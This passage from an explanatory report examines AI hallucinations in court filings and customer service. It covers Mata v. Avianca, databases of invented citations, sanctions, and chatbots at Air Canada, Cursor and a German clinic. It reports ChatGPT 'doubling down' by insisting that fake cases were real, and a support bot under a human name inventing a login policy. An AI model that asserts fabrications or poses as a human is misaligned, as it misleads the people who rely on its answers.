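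The same day, Maulsby and the other lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm mistakenly included three fake cases, *Miller*, *Varghese* and *Zicherman*, among the real ones in the list of authorities in the first version of their brief. They noticed and corrected the error themselves. Castel called it an innocent mistake, but cited it to show how easily fake opinions could cause trouble once in circulation.

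### Why the court imposed sanctions

Fortune (2023) reported that the two lawyers apologised at the hearing on 8 June and blamed ChatGPT for tricking them. Castel pressed Schwartz on his statement that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. Schwartz conceded that he had done no other research apart from the unsuccessful attempt on Fastcase.

Two weeks later, Castel ruled that both men had acted in bad faith. He needed that finding to sanction them because he had raised the question of sanctions himself. If Avianca had asked for sanctions under the same rule, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and the court could have punished conduct that was merely unreasonable.

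The finding against Schwartz rests on what he did after Avianca challenged the cases. Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research "would merely have been objectively unreasonable". But by 25 April, Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and *Zicherman*, knew that the other side could not find them, and believed that the judge could not either. He did not tell the court about his failed search for *Varghese* or about ChatGPT. In Castel's view, Schwartz was aware that the cases very probably did not exist and deliberately avoided confirming it. His misleading claim about supplementary research and his conflicting accounts of the screenshots also counted against him.

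LoDuca's bad faith began in March, when he signed the filing without checking any of the cases it cited. He then swore to the April affidavit with no basis and lied about the vacation. Even so, Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his orders.

Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, just as they use junior colleagues and databases. But he wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their ...". The main one is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The duty continues for as long as the lawyer stands by the argument, so failing to correct a false citation can be a violation too.

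Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty between them. They also had to send letters enclosing the sanctions ruling to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of one of the six fake opinions. Castel didn't order an apology because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere. The penalty was modest because the rule allows only what is needed to deter a repetition, and he took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the publicity they had already suffered.

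### Which model it was, and what the screen said

The sanctions opinion refers only to "ChatGPT", without naming the model. Schwartz almost certainly used GPT-3.5 in his original research for the 1 March filing. GPT-4 was not released until two weeks later, and Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*, identified GPT-3.5 as the model behind the consumer version of ChatGPT at the time.

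It is less certain which model Schwartz used in the later conversations. Tech Policy Press' *How should companies communicate the risks of large language models to users* notes that GPT-4 powered ChatGPT Plus after its release. Nothing in the opinion indicates whether Schwartz was using that version when he asked for copies in April or questioned ChatGPT about *Varghese*. When Willison tried to reproduce the invented opinion on 27 May, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a realistic summary of *Varghese* and sometimes replied that it could find no such case. This shows that the older model could make the error, though OpenAI might have changed it since February.

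It is also not certain what warning Schwartz saw. Maulsby and colleagues quoted a notice on ChatGPT's homepage that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". They argued that the same is true of almost any web search, and that nobody would take the notice to mean that the program invents whole cases. Their point about the wording is reasonable, since a lawyer who reads "incorrect information" might expect an outdated ruling or a wrong date, and would look up a case to check that it was still good law rather than to confirm that it existed.

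They added that new users saw further warnings, but that Schwartz had probably missed these because he had already tried ChatGPT once or twice, when his children were showing it to him. Castel, relying on Schwartz's own declaration, found that he had not used it before. If so, Schwartz should have seen the warnings for new users, but he said he did not remember any.

By late May, every page carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called clearly inadequate. In January, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) had quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". "Plausible-sounding" comes much closer to describing what went wrong in this case than either on-screen notice.

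### How well the case fits the GPT-4 card

The case shows that the GPT-4 card described a real danger in several respects, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored its warning. The March filing came 13 days before OpenAI published the card. The April affidavit came after publication, but there is no sign that either lawyer had read the card.

OpenAI warned that people working outside their own expertise would find mistakes hard to identify. Schwartz handled injury and workers' compensation claims in New York, and his own lawyers called him completely unfamiliar with the federal bankruptcy question. A specialist in aviation law might have doubted *Varghese* on sight, but finding out that a case does not exist requires no knowledge of the Montreal Convention. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fakes with ordinary searches. Schwartz could have checked too, since he knew of free websites where he could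 look up a decision by its citation, but it did not occur to him that a case could be invented.

The card's explanation of why false statements convince people also fits *Mata*. It mentions false statements mixed with detailed and accurate ones, and Schwartz later said the cases had looked reliable because they had captions, judges from the correct courts, and detailed facts and analysis. But the full text of *Varghese* is convincing only to someone who skims it. *Mata* also can't be used to test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was more convincing than earlier models, because the March citations came from an earlier model.

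ChatGPT's answers about *Varghese* are a very clear example of doubling down. They don't show whether doubling down does harm, because Schwartz may have asked too late for the answers to matter.

The card's account of how trust develops fits this case less well. OpenAI expected users to trust a model more as they found it right about things they knew, and to grow careless with time. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT the first time he used it for legal research, because of press reports, his family's recommendation and his belief that it was a search engine. He did find two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which might have reassured him about the rest, but he never said it did. His misplaced trust was still overreliance in the card's sense, but it came from misunderstanding the product rather than from long experience with it.

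ChatGPT hedged in its first answer, cautioning that the result depended on the law of the country where the plaintiff sued. Castel noted that courts have generally read the Convention as meant to set a uniform time limit, so the caution was misleading. Nothing in the record shows that the caution made Schwartz trust ChatGPT more. The case also offers no evidence on loss of skill or on whether overreliance grows as models improve.

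Overreliance also explains the March filing better than the April one. If Castel was right that Schwartz knew *Varghese* very probably did not exist, then Schwartz no longer had much trust in ChatGPT by 25 April. A lawyer who has already cited a case to a judge has reasons to hope it is real, and could stand by it out of fear of embarrassment rather than trust in ChatGPT. Schwartz maintained that he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases, but Castel rejected this as "highly dubious".

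Schwartz swore that LoDuca did not know how he had done the research, so LoDuca was trusting a longtime colleague rather than a chatbot. OpenAI suggested human review as a safeguard for high-stakes uses of GPT-4. LoDuca did review this filing, but he read it for style and relied on Schwartz for the cases, which Schwartz had got from ChatGPT.

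## Who has filed invented citations since, and how often?

By late 2026, courts around the world had written more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI had apparently invented. The standard count is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. It held 2,334 cases when the ABA Journal profiled him on 23 November in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the people who relied on the material were representing themselves, but hundreds were lawyers, and prosecutors, judges and an arbitrator have also relied on it.

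### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and realised there was little data on hallucinations in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

Charlotin counts court decisions, using criteria he explains on the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The court must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference and must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The count therefore misses fake citations that nobody notices, or that a judge notices but doesn't write about. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough, but he includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call.

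Charlotin's list includes an example of such a call among its January 2026 entries. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented litigant but did not establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through checking software he had built, which flagged at least two. He offers demonstrations of this software on the same page as the list, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

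The total also isn't a count of separate incidents, because one dispute can appear more than once. Two of the 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026 have a "(2)" after the case name, which seems to mark a second decision. A few entries involve no fake citation. The earliest, from April 2023, concerns a Brazilian lawyer who was fined for sending the country's top electoral court a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT.

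That entry predates the ruling in *Mata*, as do three others, from Western Australia, Manchester and Maine. All three involve people without lawyers.

The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By mid-May 2026 it had 1,455. Some of the growth must come from Charlotin's own efforts, since he had to find the 2023 and 2024 decisions retrospectively and probably missed more of them than of later ones.

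### Who relied on the material

Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, published the most detailed breakdown. On 12 October 2026, it downloaded the database, which then had 2,184 entries, and sorted the 1,492 from the United States by the kind of person who had relied on the material:

| American entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers, including some government lawyers | 587 | 39% |
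| Others, such as experts, judges and prosecutors | about 20 | 1% |

The pattern seems similar worldwide. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Most of the litigants who filed invented citations represented themselves, which fits OpenAI's warning about people working outside their own expertise. But these litigants could also be the majority because they use chatbots more, or because judges check their papers more carefully. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, also found that most were self-represented when she analyzed the database in October 2025. Willison quotes her as writing that it was no wonder people who can't afford a lawyer turn to free or cheap AI tools, and that it was a scandal the tools had let so many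 of them down.

Lack of expertise is less likely to explain the figures for lawyers, who are trained to look up precedents. Vaquill found 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Even if Charlotin missed half of the early cases, the increase would be very large.

Judges and prosecutors make up a small part of the list, but their mistakes can do more damage. Bloomberg Government reported that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. In one of the January entries, an appeals court ordered a California prosecutor to explain a fabricated case and two misrepresented authorities.

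### Which tools they used

Vaquill found that most of the 587 American entries involving lawyers did not name the AI tool. The tool was marked "Implied" in 321 entries and "Unidentified" in 145. Only 117 named a product. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Microsoft's Copilot, 5 Google's Gemini and 3 Perplexity.

ChatGPT may lead only because it had more users, or because lawyers who had used several tools named the most familiar one, so its lead doesn't show that it invents more cases than its rivals. The entries also seldom record which model the product was running, so readers can't use them to compare GPT-4 with its predecessors or successors.

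Between 30 and 40 of the 117 entries named a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw, Lexis or Spellbook. A lawyer might reasonably expect a specialist product to cite real cases. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tool. It is still unclear how often these products make such errors, because the database doesn't record how many lawyers used them without trouble.

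### Countries, and the British tracker

The United States accounts for 68% of the entries in Vaquill's copy, and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told the ABA Journal that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. The American share therefore reflects access to court records as much as the conduct of American lawyers. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 44 were American, three came from Israel, and Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom had one each.

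Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London, has a separate tracker for the United Kingdom. In February 2025, he knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. His list had reached 76 cases when *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) was published on 3 September, and 100 by 28 October.

In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of the 100 entries involve self-represented litigants and 18% involve lawyers or their teams. The other 18% are mixed or unclear, sometimes because an adviser had prepared the papers for someone who was otherwise unrepresented. Employment tribunals account for 24% of entries and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax and benefits disputes among others, for 21%. It is unsurprising that these tribunals top the list, since many people bring cases there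 without a lawyer.

Lee's criteria are looser than Charlotin's. He includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false citations. He warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. He calls his classification provisional, and he counts lawyers who represent themselves as self-represented.

A third count, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, is much lower. The Bureau searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). It included undisclosed AI use of any kind, such as a police officer's use of Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement. Lee's definition is narrower in that respect, but he added 24 entries in eight weeks. His list covers the whole United Kingdom and earlier years, and he accepts suspected cases, so the two totals are not directly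 comparable.

### How far an invented case can get

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases before the judge could rely on them. In several later cases, the people who should have caught invented citations missed them.

Large teams of lawyers from Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. An Ellis George lawyer used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers copied its research into the brief. The order filed in the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) found that apparently no one at either firm had checked the citations. The brief had nine wrong citations in ten pages, according to Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (2025).

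The firms had enough people to check a ten-page brief, but each may have assumed that the other had checked it. LoDuca made a similar assumption about Schwartz in *Mata*.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. He initially believed the citations and "almost" put them into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). He discovered the problem when he tried to verify some of them and couldn't.

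In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia trial judge issued an order in September 2025 that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support the points made. The order denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney, had largely prepared the order. She used AI software to draft it and to write the briefs opposing Payne's request.

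The Supreme Court of Georgia initially identified nine bad citations in the order and raised them at a hearing in March 2026. Leslie replied that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft, which someone had revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her briefs. Nine days later, she acknowledged using AI without verifying the results.

Leslie also identified twelve more citations in her trial briefs that did not support her points. Justice Land's opinion in *Payne v. State* (2026) notes that one of the twelve appears not to exist, and that the court found at least one more misused case that she had not listed. She missed errors even while checking her own work before the state's highest court.

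The court threw out the order and sent Payne's request back to the trial judge, with instructions that neither side draft the new order. It also urged other trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer might have used AI to write them. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) described *Payne* as one of the rarer cases involving a prosecutor, and unusual because a court had repeated the errors.

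In a Quebec case, the invented citations were in the decision itself. The owner of a care home sought C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for beds kept ready but empty for 23 months. The dispute went to arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of going to court. In August 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement had come too late under the parties' agreement.

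Jeanniot's own reasoning relied on five authorities that do not exist: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The reference numbers for the court decisions lead to other cases. The nearest match for the arbitration award is a real ruling about a 30-day limit, but legislation set that limit, and Jeanniot needed an example of one set by contract.

The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Under Quebec law, a court can't annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even badly wrong, so Judge Martin Sheehan had to find a fault in the procedure. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and that Jeanniot had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to review the result.

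Sheehan inferred this from the fake authorities. The health authority argued that Sheehan needed expert evidence to conclude that Jeanniot had used AI, but he held that the balance of probabilities was enough. The inference is strong, since it is difficult to think of another way an experienced arbitrator would come to cite five nonexistent sources. But in the passages translated by Sookman (2026), Sheehan added that the result could be different where AI played a minor role or concerned a less important issue. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this is the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

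The parties must now start over with a new arbitrator. The claim may fail again, because the agreement still has its time limit. When an invented authority supports a correct conclusion, the main harm is delay, expense and lost confidence in the process.

In an English case from the same year, an invented precedent appeared in a prosecutor's decision outside the courtroom. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The written record of the decision mentioned a 2024 ruling, *R v J*, three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until October, when the lawyers discovered that the ruling did not exist.

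The prosecutor then said she had meant a real 2009 House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had drawn from it were not in that decision either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judges, who called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the outcome. The boy's lawyer had accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

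For more than five months, an invented ruling was part of the official reasons for prosecuting a child, and no one outside the CPS could check it. A court filing has at least one reader with a strong motive to find mistakes, but internal decisions by prosecutors, tax officials or benefits offices often have none, and we can learn almost nothing about them from the counts.

### How sanctions have grown

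In an April 2025 ruling, the New York magistrate judge Lee Dunst wrote that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. Courts have since imposed much larger sums, as well as suspensions:

| Case | Sanction on the lawyers |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado), November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | $31,100 |
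| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon), December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 |
| *Payne v. State* (Georgia), May 2026 | Six-month suspension from the state's supreme court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit), June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The largest sums are often compensation rather than fines. In *Lacey*, $26,100 of the total covered the special master's fees and $5,000 went towards the defence's costs. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that uncovered their fake citations. Bloomberg Government reported that opposing lawyers had learned to ask for the cost of contesting filings that contained AI errors. Judges had also become less sympathetic, because a lawyer in 2025 could no longer plausibly claim not to know that AI makes things up.

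The typical penalty has hardly changed. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* paid. Only 69 of the figures were $5,000 or more. Courts had imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of the entries. The worst cases have become far more expensive, but a lawyer who promptly admits filing a fake citation can still expect a modest penalty or none.

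Self-represented litigants usually face lighter penalties. Of their 28 cases among the January 2026 entries, 16 ended with a warning. One American litigant had to pay $500. There are exceptions, such as a Texas case in which a magistrate recommended dismissing the claim permanently.

Lawyers' conduct after someone spots the error often matters more than the error itself, as it did in *Mata*. In *Crabill*, the lawyer found the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases from their filing but left in the statements of law they had supported. The judge called this a cover-up. In *Lnu* and *Fletcher v. Experian*, two federal appeals courts indicated that more candour might have brought a lighter sanction.

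In *Lacey*, Wilner sanctioned the two firms but none of their lawyers, and called the affair a "collective debacle", according to the ABA Journal. In *Payne*, two justices objected to the majority admonishing the district attorney's office as well as Leslie. They argued that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, and that this one had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

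### What the counts can bear

The databases are good evidence that the problem exists in many countries and affects professionals as well as the public. They can't show how likely an AI-assisted filing is to contain a fake citation, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

Suppose that lawyers file 20,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 200 lead to a decision about hallucinations. The next year they file 100,000 and 400 lead to a decision. The number of decisions has doubled, but the share of documents that lead to one has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Someone looking only at the database would think that lawyers had become more careless, even though they had become more careful or their tools had improved.

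There is little evidence about how many court filings are prepared with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in California's San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. Much of the technology industry is based in these counties, so the share may be lower elsewhere, and signs of AI use are not proof of it. If the true share were close to a third across the country, a list of 1,492 American decisions would represent a very small fraction of AI-assisted cases. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms during their holidays, said they used AI at work.

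The missing denominator also affects comparisons between groups. Self-represented litigants account for 59% of American entries and 64% of British ones, but this does not show that they make more mistakes per filing than lawyers. Lee says his figures do not establish comparative rates.

Detection is also uneven. Misrepresented cases are more likely than fabricated ones to escape notice. An opponent with a well-funded law firm is more likely to check citations than one without a lawyer, and a judge with a full docket may not have time. Many lower-court decisions are never published, which led Lee to tell the Guardian that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg". The real number of invented citations must therefore be higher than any of the lists suggest, though it is impossible to say by how much.

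There is also an error in the other direction, because not every nonexistent case comes from a chatbot. People mistyped citations and copied them from unreliable sources long before ChatGPT. In one of the earliest entries, a Western Australian court said only that the litigant might have had help, perhaps from an AI program. In *Gharavi v. Google*, from January 2026, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The judge accepted that the mistake came from relying on Bloomberg Law, an established research service, and refused to impose sanctions. Charlotin lists the case with Bloomberg Law in the AI tool column.

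The evidence that AI invented the citation in *R v J* is also inconclusive. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) notes that the judgment does not mention AI or explain how the citation arose. The Guardian reported that it understood an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case, and the CPS said the error came from online legal research. AI is therefore the likely source, but this is an inference. Many other cases probably rest on similar inferences, since the tool is marked "Implied" in more than half of the American entries involving lawyers.

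### Few cases, or a heavy burden?

Charlotin is not alarmed. He told the ABA Journal, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His quarterly totals fell during 2026. He has also said that AI is good for the legal profession overall and gives more people access to justice. His opinion carries some weight because he has probably read more of these decisions than anyone else and has little to gain from playing them down.

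Many judges disagree. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors. Dunst complained that five fake cases had forced him to research lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine question of procedure. The Georgia justices wrote that they had been "sidetracked" from deciding Payne's appeal.

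AI-written filings can also make extra work for judges when every citation is genuine, because judges have to read all of a longer document. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Guardian that three pages from a lawyer could become "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI".

Both views can be right. Charlotin is justified in saying that a few thousand decisions over three and a half years is a small number beside the millions of cases that courts handle. But a chatbot can produce a fake citation in seconds, while the people who receive it may spend hours confirming that it doesn't exist and then have to hold a hearing on how to respond. In *Lacey*, the special master's fees came to $26,100 in a dispute over a ten-page brief.

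## What happened when customer-service chatbots gave wrong answers?

On 14 February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a customer who had received wrong advice from the chatbot on the airline's website. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has become the usual example of a company paying for an AI hallucination, although the chatbot was probably not a language model. Later incidents at a software company, a German clinic and New York City's government are better evidence that customer-service bots make up rules and facts.

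A customer who asks about a company's refund policy is in a weaker position than a lawyer who receives a doubtful citation, because the customer usually has only the company's word to rely on.

### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes the reply from a screenshot.

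The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip, which contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight to Toronto and, five days later, C$845.38 for the flight home.

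Moffatt first requested a refund on 17 November, and the emails continued into February. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The representative also pointed out the link. Air Canada said it offered a $200 coupon, but it offered no refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

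### How the tribunal reached its decision

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case from the written submissions, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had not used that term. To succeed, a claimant must prove five things, and Rivers accepted all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was providing a service and Moffatt was its customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate or misleading.
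3. Air Canada was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, with no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having flown at the last minute only because a reduced fare seemed to be available.

The finding of negligence has the least support. Rivers did not describe what reasonable care would have involved, and he had no evidence of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted this gap and suggested the airline might have argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. That argument would have been hard to win, because the chatbot's reply linked to the page that contradicted it, and anyone at the airline who compared the two would have seen the problem.

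Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline did not explain, but later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline, as does a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. The airline's own argument is, if anything, odder, because it would also excuse a company from responsibility for what its human staff tell customers.

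Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had argued that the correct rule was available on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, a lawyer at the firm Dentons concluded that a link to the real policy does not make up for a wrong summary of it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not file a copy of them, so that defence failed too.

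Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. Moffatt had asked for $880.

This small-claims ruling binds no other court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told colleagues that it was "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Its central principle was not new. Sookman points to a 1972 case in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed, and declared, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That court assumed that computers do only what their programmers tell them. The assumption fits a chatbot with prewritten answers reasonably well, but it fits a language model less well, because the developer never wrote or saw the answer in question.

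### Was it a hallucination?

Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and four months before the GPT-4 card. Language models already existed, so the date alone doesn't rule one out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but a spokesperson later said that it was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The magazine concluded that the chatbot was not AI-driven and noted that some news coverage had called it an AI chatbot.

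Many older customer-service bots match a question to an answer that an employee wrote in advance. If Air Canada's bot worked this way, somebody wrote the sentence about 90 days, or left it in place when the policy changed, and other customers who asked the same question would have got the same wrong answer. The mistake would then be more like a misprint on a web page than the invented rulings in *Mata*, and Rivers's comparison with a static page would fit almost exactly. The comparison fits a language model less well, because the model can give two customers different answers and the company can't check them all beforehand.

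*Moffatt* is therefore poor evidence for OpenAI's warning about hallucination. It may still be relevant to the warning about overreliance, since a customer can't tell from a chat window whether a person wrote the reply in advance or a model just generated it.

### Who trusted the chatbot too much?

The GPT-4 card describes overreliance as a failure of vigilance, but Moffatt was hardly careless. Moffatt asked about the airline's policy on its own website and also phoned to ask about the price. Rivers found the customer's trust reasonable. Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot only in the literal sense of trusting it more than its accuracy warranted, because the answer was wrong.

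The description may suit Air Canada better, but the decision does not establish this. The airline knew the real policy and could test the chatbot at leisure, while a customer booking a flight for the next day could not be expected to. Overreliance also requires trust, however, and the decision contains no evidence of what the airline's staff believed about the chatbot. They may have had confidence in it or given it little thought, and either could lead to the same mistake.

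By February 2023, the airline had accepted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but it still refused the refund, so misplaced trust does not explain why the dispute reached a tribunal. Schwartz likewise stood by the cases ChatGPT gave him in *Mata* after he had strong reason to doubt them.

### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, a customer-support bot almost certainly hallucinated a company policy. Users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them asked customer support about it, an AI bot called "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*. eWeek quotes the nonexistent policy, under which Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

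The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, an Anysphere co-founder, then wrote "We have no such policy" and apologised. He said the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Anysphere also began labelling its AI email replies.

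The invented rule was persuasive because it explained the logouts Cursor users had already noticed, and software companies do sometimes limit the number of devices. It also made a possible software fault look like a deliberate decision, which might have discouraged people from reporting the fault. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* says that a made-up policy carries more authority when it comes through a company's own support channel.

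These customers can hardly be called overreliant on AI. The email was signed with a person's name, so at least some of them presumably thought an employee had written it and were trusting the company. OpenAI's card had advised developers not to suggest that a system is human. Labeling the email as AI-generated would have helped by giving customers a reason to doubt the answer, though not a way to check it, because a company is unlikely to publish a list of rules it doesn't have.

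### The German clinic and its doctors' titles

The most detailed ruling on an AI chatbot's false statements to customers comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither has completed specialist training. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were, praised their expertise and offered to book an appointment.

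Two more questions produced two more titles, "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", neither of which exists in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent the clinic a formal warning a week later. The clinic switched the chatbot off, admitted the error and called it a regrettable technical mistake. But it would not pay the association's costs of €260 or sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, so the association sued.

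Aesthetify's defence shows a company trusting its chatbot too much. The clinic said a contractor had trained the system only on the clinic's website texts and frequently asked questions, which both sides agreed contained no false claims about the two directors. It argued that a sensible business would therefore have seen no need to guard against false answers about them. But a chatbot can hallucinate even when its source texts are accurate, which many people probably don't realise.

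The website had once advertised specialist titles for other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left. The chatbot may have attached a colleague's title to the directors, especially as the question already contained it. That would not explain the two titles that don't exist.

On 12 May 2026, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the system worked autonomously and that no human had decided what it would say. The judges compared the chatbot to an online contract generator, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as a means by which its operator acts. They acknowledged that the generator assembled passages written by people, while the chatbot perhaps did not, but they did not think this mattered because both companies had chosen to offer the software to customers.

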